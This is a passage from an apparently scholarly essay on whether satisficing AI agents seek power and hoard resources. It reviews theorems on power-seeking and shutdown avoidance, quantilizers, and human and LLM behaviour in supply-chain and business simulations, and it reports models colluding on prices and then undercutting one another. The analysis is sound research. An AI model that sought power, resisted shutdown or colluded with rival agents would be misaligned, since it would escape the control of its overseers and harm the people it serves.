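The firms that needed visas but did not lobby are the hardest to classify. They had a clear interest in the law, so they were probably not indifferent to it. The cost of starting to lobby may have deterred them. Or, as Cyert and March would expect, they may have looked for solutions close to what they already did, moved some jobs abroad or hired more Americans, and never considered lobbying. For a firm that already employed lobbyists, lobbying was the closest solution.

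Sixty percent of the firms that already lobbied changed the issues they lobbied on from one year to the next, and some took up visas although they used very few. Once a firm has the means to influence policy, it seems to use them freely, even on issues that matter little to it. This suggests that cost or habit keeps other firms from lobbying more than a lack of interest does. But the firms that lobby may have started because they were unusually keen on influence, in which case the majority that don't lobby would behave differently with the same means.

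## What theorems say about AI agents that do not maximize

Researchers who study firms and agencies can seldom separate the effects of satisficing from those of other influences, such as habits, costs and managers' careers. Theorists avoid this problem by defining how an imaginary agent chooses and then proving what it would do. Most of their results about resources and power concern maximizers. A few also cover agents that settle for good enough, and the implications of those results depend on how the agent chooses among the options that are good enough.

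### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that satisficing agents might turn themselves into maximizers, in which case it would hardly matter how they started out. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. For example, if it values each paperclip at 1 and its level is 9, it is content when it is 90 percent sure of having made ten.

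Suppose this agent can rewrite its own program. A maximizer with the same utility function U never does worse on average than a satisficer in the same position:

E[U if a maximizer acts] ≥ E[U if a satisficer acts]

If a satisficer has a plan that meets its target, turning itself into a maximizer would meet the target too. Modifying itself is easier than following the plan when the plan is complicated and the modification is simple. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless somebody has programmed them very well not to turn themselves into maximizers.

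The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer would be good enough, but not that it is necessary. As one reader objected, an agent that already expects to reach its target has no need to change. Another reader, BruceyB, described a case in which the agent does need to become a maximizer. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally knows she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 clips, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

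The example depends on Sally judging one move at a time. If she could decide at the start to refuse the 9 clips, she would reach her target without changing anything else about herself. If her target were 8, she would reach it without changing at all. So satisficers are under pressure to become maximizers mainly when their target is close to the best they could achieve.

An agent's behavior also depends on whether its target applies to the average outcome or the actual one. Armstrong's agent has a target for the average number of paperclips, so it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of nine million paperclips as readily as nine certain ones. An agent that gave no value to clips beyond the ninth would refuse that gamble. But that agent would be maximizing a bounded utility function, and like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it would always have a reason to make its nine clips a little more certain.

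A later post, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017), restated the point more exactly. Any plan that a maximizer would choose is also acceptable to a satisficer that can reach its target, but a satisficer may accept plans that a maximizer would reject. Armstrong also considered agents that must keep their expected utility within a range, such as 4 to 6, which rules out the extreme plans that maximizers prefer. But such an agent could still do everything needed for a utility of 10 and then toss a coin to decide whether to destroy the result, since its expected utility would be 5.

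A reader asked whether this kind of satisficer would gather resources just to raise its probability of staying within its target range from 99.9 percent to 99.999 percent. The reply was that it could, but would not have to. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a plan that works 90 percent of the time has an expected utility of 0.9, which is already within the target range of 0.8 to 1. To predict what a satisficer will do, we therefore need to know how it chooses among the plans it would accept.

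### Counting outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it best for a maximizer to keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the agent does not have to maximize for this to hold. It is enough for its way of making decisions to be retargetable, meaning that changing a parameter, such as the agent's goal, redirects it from one kind of outcome to another.

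They illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and finishes with either a cherry or an apple. Let A stand for death and B for the two fruits. The player values one of the three outcomes at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0, so there are six ways to assign the values.

Take a maximizer that values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. It goes left and dies. If we swap the values of death and the cherry, it survives and takes the cherry, and if we instead swap those of death and the apple, it takes the apple. Each assignment that leads to death has two such counterparts that lead to survival, and no two assignments share a counterpart. The maximizer therefore survives under four of the six possible assignments.

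The general theorem extends this counting argument. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that an agent with parameter θ brings about an outcome in the set X. If the decision rule is retargetable from A to B in n different ways, then among all the reshuffled versions of any parameter,

(number with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ)) ≥ n × (number with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ))

In Pac-Man, n is 2 because death can be swapped with either of two fruits. If staying alive made 500 outcomes possible and dying only one, n would be 500.

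An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* shows that the theorem covers every decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of each option. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that always picks the outcome it ranks worst. That agent also survives in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes it could rank worst are fruits and the third is death.

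The satisficer in the appendix picks at random among all outcomes worth at least a threshold t. Its chance of choosing from X is

(number of outcomes in X worth at least t) / (number of all outcomes worth at least t)

With a threshold of 5, exactly two outcomes are always good enough. In two of the six assignments, death is worth 0, so both good-enough outcomes are fruits and the player always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are good enough, so he survives half the time. Averaged over all six assignments, his chance of survival is (2 × 1 + 4 × ½)/6, or two-thirds.

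This tendency is weaker than the maximizer's, even though both choose fruit two-thirds of the time on average. The maximizer prefers fruit in four assignments and death in two. The satisficer favors fruit in two and is equally likely to choose fruit or death in the other four. It satisfies the theorem because it never favors death. A player that ignored the values and picked one of the three outcomes at random would also get fruit two-thirds of the time. The satisficer's average therefore comes from the number of outcomes that involve survival, and we would learn nothing about its goals by watching it stay alive.

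### When the agent searches in order

Simon's satisficer takes the first good-enough option it finds, rather than drawing at random from all of them. This changes the result of Turner and Tadepalli's example. In a variation that is not in their paper, the player checks death first, accepts it if it is good enough, and otherwise takes a fruit that is.

| Value of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Random choice, threshold 5 | Death checked first, threshold 5 | Death checked first, threshold 10 |
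|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Death | Death or fruit, equal odds | Death | Death |
| 10, 0, 5 | Death | Death or fruit, equal odds | Death | Death |
| 5, 10, 0 | Fruit | Death or fruit, equal odds | Death | Fruit |
| 5, 0, 10 | Fruit | Death or fruit, equal odds | Death | Fruit |
| 0, 10, 5 | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit |
| 0, 5, 10 | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit |
| Average share of fruit | 4 in 6 | 4 in 6 | 2 in 6 | 4 in 6 |

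With a threshold of 5, the player survives in two of the six cases if he checks death first, in four if he checks it between the two fruits, and in all six if he checks it last. The average survival rate over all possible orders is again two-thirds, so Turner and Tadepalli's random satisficer behaves like an average over agents that search in different orders, though any particular agent may be far from that average.

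The gap widens as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 outcomes require survival, the other is death, and half are good enough. Over all assignments, the random satisficer dies in one of every 1,000 cases, while a satisficer that checks death first dies in half of them. Adding another million outcomes that require survival would not change the second result, because that satisficer never looks at them when death is good enough.

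This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers rules that depend only on expected utility, and this player's choice also depends on the order in which he looks. But it does limit what the theorem implies about organizations, which usually search near the problem first. If the print shop needs $20,000 more profit and the owner can get it by repairing the jamming press, she stops searching. She never considers a thousand other adequate plans, which might involve buying a competitor or borrowing heavily. Search that starts close to current practice therefore favors modest plans, at least when that practice is modest.

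An agent could also gather resources because that is the first solution it tries. If it had learned from experience that getting more money or computing power solves most problems, it might do so even when a simple repair would work. The firms that already employed lobbyists may similarly have lobbied on the visa issue because they had learned to try lobbying first.

A higher aspiration level makes the search order matter less. At a level of 10, only one outcome is good enough, so the player who checks death first makes the same choices as a maximizer. If an organization's aspiration level rises with its own results and those of its peers, its choices may move toward a maximizer's without any change in how it decides, as long as the level rises faster than the organization's opportunities.

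If the standard is higher than anything the agent can achieve, it may never stop searching. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learner that faces the same few actions again and again and rates each one by

(its share of past trials) × (its average result − the aspiration level)

For example, suppose the learner has tried one action 80 percent of the time, with an average result of 6, and a second action 20 percent of the time, with an average of 8. If its aspiration level is 5, the ratings are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so it stays with the first action, although the second has given better results on average. If the level is 9, both averages fall short and the ratings are −2.4 and −0.2, so it switches to the second. But each new trial of the second action lowers its rating, so the learner sometimes returns to the first and ends up using the second about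 three-quarters of the time.

This learner has no resources to gather, so the model doesn't show that unsatisfied agents accumulate them. It does show that a satisficer gets the protection of stopping early only if it can meet its standard. A real-world agent that kept falling short would run out of modest plans and try more ambitious ones.

### Random outcomes, random actions and imitation

The player in Turner and Tadepalli's example can bring about any outcome he chooses, which is a lot to assume about an agent with limited rationality. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish choosing a random outcome from taking random actions, which they compare to driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A driver needs fuel, a working car and a route to reach a randomly chosen destination, but will soon hit something if he turns the wheel at random. Similarly, a Pac-Man who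 moved at random would probably run into a ghost early on, no matter how many outcomes a capable player could reach.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" uses *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example, an adventure game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items in a temple full of traps. The game can end on far more screens if the player leaves the first room than if he stays. An agent that chose a final screen at random and knew how to reach it would therefore almost always leave. But DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explores this game so poorly that it never leaves the first room, whichever items the designer rewards. The designer cannot make it leave by changing its goal, so it is not retargetable in this respect.

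A somewhat better algorithm might explore three more rooms. In the first room it can pick up a key, and farther on it can also get a sword. If the key is worth more than the sword, the agent may stay where it is. If the designer swaps the two values, it goes to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to generally be more retargetable, because people value an algorithm they can direct to many different tasks.

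Limited ability and satisficing thus restrain an agent in different ways. DQN stays in the first room because it lacks the ability to leave, and that restraint disappears as algorithms improve. An agent that stops looking because it finds the key good enough would stay however competent it was. In organizations, such as the firms that never lobbied, the two restraints are hard to tell apart.

Some agents are not retargetable because they don't choose by the value of outcomes. An agent that only imitates people makes the same moves if we swap the utilities of death and the cherry. It will gather about as many resources as the people it copies. Its developers can make it retargetable by training it further with rewards, to the extent that the rewards change which outcomes it brings about.

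Turner and Tadepalli also use the word "goal" carefully, because a reward changes an agent during training, but the trained agent need not care about the reward or pursue it in new situations. Strictly, then, it is the training process that is retargetable and the resulting agent that seeks power. They add that their results do not prove anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. The results would not be concerning if the agents shared human interests, and would be less concerning if people could redirect an agent's immediate actions but not its final outcomes.

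None of these examples involves hoarding. Pac-Man stays alive and the explorer leaves a room, but neither stores more than it needs for its chosen outcome. To apply these theorems to resources, we would have to show that most outcomes an agent might choose require large reserves, rather than just enough resources to reach them.

### How strong is the case for maximizers?

Even a maximizer does not always prefer more power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines this with decision trees, in which an agent's path depends partly on its choices and partly on chance. Each position in the tree gives the agent access to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). A position is more powerful if that set is larger, and Tarsney considers four definitions of "larger". He then asks which of two positions an agent with randomly generated goals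 would choose.

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and some more | More likely than not |
| A set that is larger than the other in every direction | Almost certain |
| Every lottery the other offers and some more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| A set that is larger in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely than not |

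Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so having more of them could expand an agent's set of possibilities in every direction. This would support the claim that maximizers seek resources, though Tarsney warns that it involves a good deal of idealization. In real choices, each option usually opens some possibilities and closes others, so there may be no ranking of the options under any of the four definitions.

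The results also assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. He doubts the argument, similar to Omohundro's, that competition or training would eliminate every other kind of agent.

The results are much weaker for a satisficer. Suppose an agent has an expected utility of 0.9 in its present position and could have 0.99 in a more powerful one, but moving there carries a risk p of ending up with 0. A maximizer moves if (1 − p) × 0.99 is more than 0.9, which means a risk below about 9 percent. A satisficer with a standard of 0.8 has no need to move, but it would find the move acceptable if (1 − p) × 0.99 is at least 0.8, which allows a risk of up to about 19 percent. A satisficer may therefore take a gamble for power that a maximizer would reject, though it has no reason to look for one. If its present position were worth only 0.7, it would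 have to find something better, and the gamble might be the first acceptable option.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Take four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, and the others have a chance of 1/6 each. Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants:

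- An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It rules out the bad outcome in the first position and expects 1, compared with 5/6 in the second.
- An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and three at 0. It expects 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second.

A satisficer with a modest standard is similar to the agent that is easy to please. Most outcomes are good enough for it, so power is useful to it mainly for preventing the few bad ones. In an organization, this would look more like keeping a reserve against a bad year than expanding or campaigning for influence.

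The theory is most predictive when an agent could gain something close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximizer would find that attractive unless its other prospects were already very good or it had to sacrifice a great deal. In a world with many powerful agents, none can get close to absolute power. Seeking more power is risky there, and an agent may have to give up things it values. Tarsney gives the example of "a quiet, carefree, private life". Firms and agencies operate in such a world, so their restraint is little evidence of how an AI system with a real chance of taking control would behave, as Bostrom's conditions also imply.

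The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more skeptical. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. He grants that power is always useful if it is defined as, for instance, the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, but he finds that claim uninteresting. Thorstad reports that Gallow does find that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. However, disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with. An agent that tends to keep an option open also need not do everything it can to make sure the option never disappears. For example, an owner who keeps a credit line for the print shop might not pay for a second one in case the bank cancels the first.

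### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad raises three objections to the 2021 model for maximizers. He thinks many of them also apply to its successors, which would include the results on satisficers.

The first objection is that the theorems do not show that agents hoard resources. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open, and argue from these that agents will avoid being shut down. They only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner and Tadepalli's later version partly answers this objection, since it applies to any sets of outcomes and not only to survival. The same counting argument would apply to resources if most of the outcomes an agent could choose required large amounts of them. But that is an assumption about the world that the theorem does not establish, so the objection still holds for hoarding.

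The second objection is that the problem the theorems describe would be too easy to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move around in it forever, doing harmless things such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there. In the Pac-Man example, suppose death led to any of 1,000 dreams. The two fruits would then be 2 of 1,002 outcomes, and a satisficer that picks at random among the good-enough outcomes would get fruit in 0.2 percent of cases, averaged over all assignments.

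One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see the dreams as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If we may merge outcomes that an agent would consider equivalent, we can't count them without knowing what the agent cares about. A better reply is that people build AI agents to affect the world outside the machine, so the agents will probably care about differences between states of a factory more often than differences between dreams. This supports the conclusion for many realistic agents, but it requires an assumption about their goals that the theorems were supposed to do without.

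Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would become a robber if the values he places on the two were swapped, but that doesn't mean he avoids robbery only by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of reshuffled values that favor crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI agent that is reasonably good at learning values and is trained in reasonably well-chosen environments could be very unlikely to end up with most of the goals counted in the theorems.

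The best reply is that reshuffling is a way to represent ignorance. Tarsney uses it this way because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another. He notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. But he does not argue that the goals of real AI agents are anything like random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give them good ones. The better training works, the more persuasive Thorstad's objection is and the less alarming the theorems are, but neither the objection nor the theorems show how well it works.

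Training can affect both a satisficer's goals and the order in which it considers its options. A developer who fails to give an agent quite the right goal might still teach it to start with ordinary methods that use few resources. But if training rewards agents for starting every task by getting as much money or access as they can, they might learn to try that first.

### Designs that limit how hard an agent tries

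Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is one attempt to design an agent that avoids extreme plans. It starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often a sensible person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected result and picks at random from the top few percent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap in which one is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but an agent that optimizes as hard as it can may pick the rotten one.

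Suppose the base distribution contains 10,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the best expected result involves seizing a huge amount of resources. A maximizer always picks that plan, while a quantilizer that draws from the top 1 percent picks it with probability 1 in 100, because the top 1 percent contains 100 plans. In general, a quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q takes any given action with at most 1/q times the action's probability under the base distribution.

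This guarantee weakens over repeated decisions. If the quantilizer makes 100 separate decisions of this kind, the chance that it seizes the resources at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The base distribution matters even more. Turner and Tadepalli show that if the base distribution gives every outcome the same probability, the counting argument for their satisficer also applies to a quantilizer. If most outcomes require a lot of resources, the quantilizer will usually gather them. With a base distribution drawn from the plans of real companies, it would tend to keep some cash, because most companies do, and would seldom attempt anything that companies almost never do. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where we could get a distribution we can trust.

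Quantilizers also give up performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making an agent optimize less strongly restricts all of its planning, good and bad, and does not expect the added safety to justify the lost performance. A company that used the quantilizer above could get better results by narrowing its choice from the top 1 percent of plans to the top 0.01 percent. But with 10,000 plans, that would leave only the best one, so the quantilizer would become a maximizer. The paper also discusses a different limit, training agents only on what happens within a short period. Such an agent should have little reason to build up reserves that would pay off only later.

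Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, replace maximizing altogether. The user chooses several quantities to track and specifies a set of acceptable totals, called an aspiration set. For instance, an agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c euros, the set is

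o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10, with o and a at least 0

The agent never combines these quantities into one score. Before each step, it calculates which totals it can still reach, chooses an action, and adjusts the aspiration set for what remains. For example, after buying four apples for €3, it needs six more pieces of fruit for at most €7. Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets any feasible aspiration on average, provided that the world is finite, the agent has a correct model of it, and the agent can never return to an earlier state.

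Unlike a simple satisficer, this kind of agent can have a target with an upper limit as well as a lower one. It has no use for an eleventh apple, and its task can include a cap on spending. But the limits apply to averages, so buying 20 apples for €20 half the time and none the rest of the time would also meet the target. They also cover only quantities that the user thought to include. The set above would not rule out getting the fruit by lending the shopkeeper money and calling in a favor.

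Many different plans usually fulfill the aspiration, so Dima and colleagues add separate safety criteria that steer the agent toward conservative behavior. These criteria determine which of the acceptable plans the agent carries out, whereas search order determined this in the Pac-Man variation. A designer who wanted an agent to leave resources alone could make that one of the criteria, and the agent would still buy its ten pieces of fruit.

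## Experiments with people and AI agents

How a satisficer uses resources depends on how it searches, and we can only learn how people and current AI systems search by watching them. Experiments have an advantage over company accounts because the experimenter sets the goal and knows how many resources it takes to reach it. Participants who end up with more than that have either made a mistake or wanted something besides the goal.

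### Hoarding when nothing is scarce

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the late 1950s in which players run a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. In each round, every player decides how much beer to order from the next company up the chain, and deliveries take time to arrive. The players try to minimize the chain's total cost, and are usually charged 50 cents for each case in stock and $1 for each case they fail to deliver (Kim, *MIT's 'Beer Game' explains panic's impact*). John Sterman reports in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* that both students and experienced managers run up costs about ten times higher than necessary.

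Players normally have some reason to stock up, since they don't know what customers will buy. In *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here* (2015), Sterman and Gokhan Dogan analyzed a version of the game that removes every such reason. Customers bought the same amount each week, which *When Less Leads to More*, an earlier paper on the game by Dogan and Sterman, gives as four cases. All the players knew this and knew that the others knew it. Prices never changed, the brewery had unlimited capacity, and each supplier had only one customer, so nobody could lose out to a rival buyer. The players only had to keep ordering four cases a week.

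Almost all the players ordered far more beer than they needed, then cut back when it arrived. Twenty-two percent placed orders of more than 25 times the demand, or over 100 cases when customers were buying four.

Some of this is a mistake about deliveries. Sterman had earlier described players' orders with a rule of roughly this form:

order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·cases on order)

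Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close at once, and β is the share of undelivered orders that the player takes into account. In Sterman's 1989 experiment, β averaged only 0.34. Suppose a player wants ten more cases, tries to close the whole gap at once, and counts 34 percent of the extra cases already on order. She orders 10 extra cases in the first week, 6.6 in the second, 4.4 in the third and 2.9 in the fourth. If the first delivery takes four weeks, she will have ordered almost 24 extra cases by then, and will unintentionally build up a much larger reserve than she wanted.

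Sterman and Dogan argue that this mistake is only part of the explanation. They extended the rule to allow for hoarding, in which players want a bigger safety stock, and for phantom ordering, in which they order more than they need to meet demand. For example, a buyer who expects to receive only half of each order might ask for eight cases to get four. The data strongly supported the extended rule, especially for players who had placed very large orders. Sterman and Dogan speculate that a late delivery or an unexpectedly large customer order causes stress, which triggers an old impulse to hoard. But their estimates come from the players' orders, which don't show what the players felt.

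A rival explanation is that the players didn't trust one another. *Order Stability in Supply Chains* calls this coordination risk. A player who knows exactly what customers will buy may still hold some stock in case the supplier or the next company down the chain acts foolishly. Given how people play, that precaution is sensible, which weakens Sterman and Dogan's claim that hoarding was never rational. But it can hardly justify an order for 100 cases. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because stocking up to guard against erratic partners makes a player look erratic to them.

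The game shows that people with limited rationality can gather resources that harm their own goal. Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to acquire resources because resources are useful, but in the game every extra case of beer raised the costs the players were trying to reduce. The players also didn't keep accumulating, because they stopped ordering once the beer arrived.

### Asking for more than you need

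In experiments on budgetary slack, one participant usually knows how much he can produce or what a project will cost, but another participant or the experimenter does not. The first participant proposes a budget or target, and slack is the difference between what he could do and what he commits to.

How people are paid makes a large difference. Imagine a press operator at the print shop who can finish exactly 100 jobs a week and proposes his own target. One scheme pays him $5 for every job above the target. Another pays him $4 for every job in the target and $2 for every job above it, but deducts $6 for every job he falls short (the figures are invented).

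| Target he proposes | Pay for beating the target | Pay under the second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 80 jobs | $100 | $360 |
| 100 jobs | $0 | $400 |
| 110 jobs | $0 | $380 |

The first scheme rewards him for understating what he can do, while under the second he earns most by telling the truth. Experiments find less slack under truth-inducing schemes like the second, and more when the superior knows less about the subordinate's work. When experimenters let the superior reject a proposed budget, slack fell by about half. Superiors who allowed more slack expected more effort in return and on average got it, much as Cyert and March's firm keeps its members by paying more than it has to. Monitoring can increase slack when pay depends on performance.

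Participants often claim less slack than they could get away with, because of social norms and concern for fairness and their reputation. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is the same kind of restraint. This restraint may weaken when the benefit goes to others. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) studied managers who share the gains from slack with other employees, and predicted that sharing would make misreporting easier to justify. Later results support the related idea that managers find it easier to justify a false budget when they don't benefit directly from the slack. If so, a department head who wouldn't pad her own expenses might still pad the department's budget for her staff.

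### Language models in the supply chain

Researchers now give similar tasks to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had a model play each of the four roles in the Beer Game, with instructions to minimize costs. The best set-up used Qwen-3 4B, a small model, and incurred costs up to 80 percent lower than those of teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech students. But the models' results varied widely. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 and once reached 8,644.

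A hard limit on spending cut average costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, because an agent that had run out of stock could no longer afford an enormous order. Jensen hoped that debt would restrain managers in a similar way, but his managers spent too much because they liked to, while these agents misjudged what they needed. Taking the most common answer out of 100 did not make the orders steadier. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a stable way of managing stock and that random variation in single answers was not the main problem.

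A more recent test is closer to the question of reserves. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulates a supply chain in which a factory ships goods through a port to an importer, who supplies a wholesaler, who supplies a retailer. Customers buy an average of four units a day. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50 percent chance of closing the port for three days. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent. The agents have instructions to minimize the whole chain's costs.

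A simple benchmark rule keeps stock at a fixed level and, after a warning, has the importer add the expected shortage:

chance of closure × days closed × daily demand = 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units

This rises to 8.4 units if the chance is 70 percent. The factory also orders more, passing on the importer's extra demand. Joo and colleagues compared this rule with four current models on ten patterns of customer demand.

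| Who runs the chain | Extra units ordered on days 11–15, if the update was bad | Cost in normal weather, compared with the simple rule | Effect of the warnings on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 14.0 | – | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +4% | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +16% | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +44% | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +77% | +169.4 |

Three of the four models bought about two to three times as much extra stock as the expected shortage required. For comparison, the chain using the simple rule costs about 593 in normal weather. The cost increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but those for Opus and Sonnet occurred in all ten demand patterns.

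Much of the excess came from companies that the port doesn't supply directly. When Sonnet ran the retailer, it gave the possible closure as a reason for "ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer". The wholesaler and the importer were building buffers too, and goods in the retailer's storeroom were no longer available to the importer when the port closed. No one decided how large the total buffer would be, as happens when department heads each ask for 5 percent too much. Joo and colleagues found that even the simple rule raises costs if all four companies follow it, however small the buffers.

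The stock in such a chain is partly a shared resource, and the Sonnet chain managed it worst. Its agents counted at most 27 percent of the goods already on order, and at two of the companies they ordered more when more was on its way. The other three models counted 47 to 90 percent, more than Sterman's human players did. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that LLM agents undercount goods on order, so some models make this human mistake too, though not all to the same degree.

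Opus and Sonnet kept more stock than they needed even in normal weather, when their higher costs came mainly from holding that extra stock. But the amounts were limited. Four companies that each order four units a day order about 80 in five days, so Opus's 46.8 extra units were an increase of nearly 60 percent, far below the human orders of more than 25 times demand. All four models also ordered more on average after a bad update than after a good one. This looks more like badly calculated precaution than a liking for stock. The models worked with low reasoning effort and a single version of the instructions, and either could affect the result.

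Instructions matter even more in *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of American drug shortages. An LLM acts for hospitals and other buyers. Its instructions make patient safety the top priority and allow it to stockpile, as long as it weighs the cost. When the regulator issued alerts before a shortage was certain, the agent stockpiled more and shortages took longer to resolve. This supports the view that warnings increase stockpiling, but it cannot show that an agent would have thought of stockpiling by itself, because the instructions had already suggested it.

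*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) shows how easily such results can mislead. Three small models ran four companies through 12 rounds, and some games included a fire at the supplier's plant. Amar screened the agents' public messages for signs of hoarding and flagged five, but all were harmless when read. In one, for example, a supplier explained why it was slowing production. In the first set of games, 22 of one model's 288 decisions were technical failures that the software had recorded as orders of zero. Amar also repeated games that had no such failures, using the same model and customers, and the size of the swings in a company's orders still differed by as much as 17 times. A single dramatic game is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

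### Told to make as much money as possible

In another group of tests, an AI agent runs a simulated business for months or years, and a growing cash balance counts as success. *AutoVend* (2026), for example, gives the agent 20 vending machines and $40,000 and instructs it to maximize net assets, which include unsold goods at cost, over 180 days. The earlier *Vending-Bench* (2025) also scores net worth, while *Vending-Bench 2* scores the money balance at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's page on the test.

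Agents in these tests are told to accumulate money, so when they do, it isn't evidence of instrumental convergence, because money is the goal itself. The tests are still useful for measuring how well agents gather resources and for seeing what they do to get them.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, each of which started with ¥100,000 and could run up to four online stores for a year. The aim was to end the year with as much money as possible. The results varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with an average of ¥1,431,425, although it ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers, and four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

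In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a company starts with $1 million, and only three models finished any run with more than that. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.31 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so reporting only its best run would make it look much better at accumulating money than it was. A simple fixed strategy finished with $15.76 million, more than any model.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts an LLM in charge of the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. The run ends with a score of zero if the cash balance falls below zero, so survival comes before growth. Each month the agent can try to raise money, close the books to see the company's finances accurately, or do nothing. Investors may refuse, and if they agree, they provide 70 to 100 percent of the sum one to six months later. A sensible agent therefore asks for money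 before it needs it, and asks for more than it needs.

A strong tendency to gather resources would have helped in this task, yet only 16 percent of the runs by 11 models survived to the end. We can't tell from this result how hard the agents in the failed runs tried to gather resources, since refused requests and expensive loans can also ruin a company. But it shows that an agent can have a clear reason and a way to build a reserve and still run out of money.

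Some agents also try to influence their competitors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which three models ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. In Amar's games, no agent proposed a side deal involving money. Those models were smaller, but the rules also banned such deals and warned the agents that the game recorded violations. Agents that seek influence in one setting may therefore not seek it in another because of what they have been told.

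In 2025 Anthropic let a modified version of Claude run a small but real shop in its San Francisco office, and Claude did the opposite of hoarding. The shop lost money, in part because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost. An agent that valued money for its own sake, or saw clearly how useful it was to the shop, would have refused. Claude seems to have been too eager to please its customers. That is a mistake in running a shop, and it tells us little about how a more capable shopkeeper would treat its reserves.

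### When the money might run out

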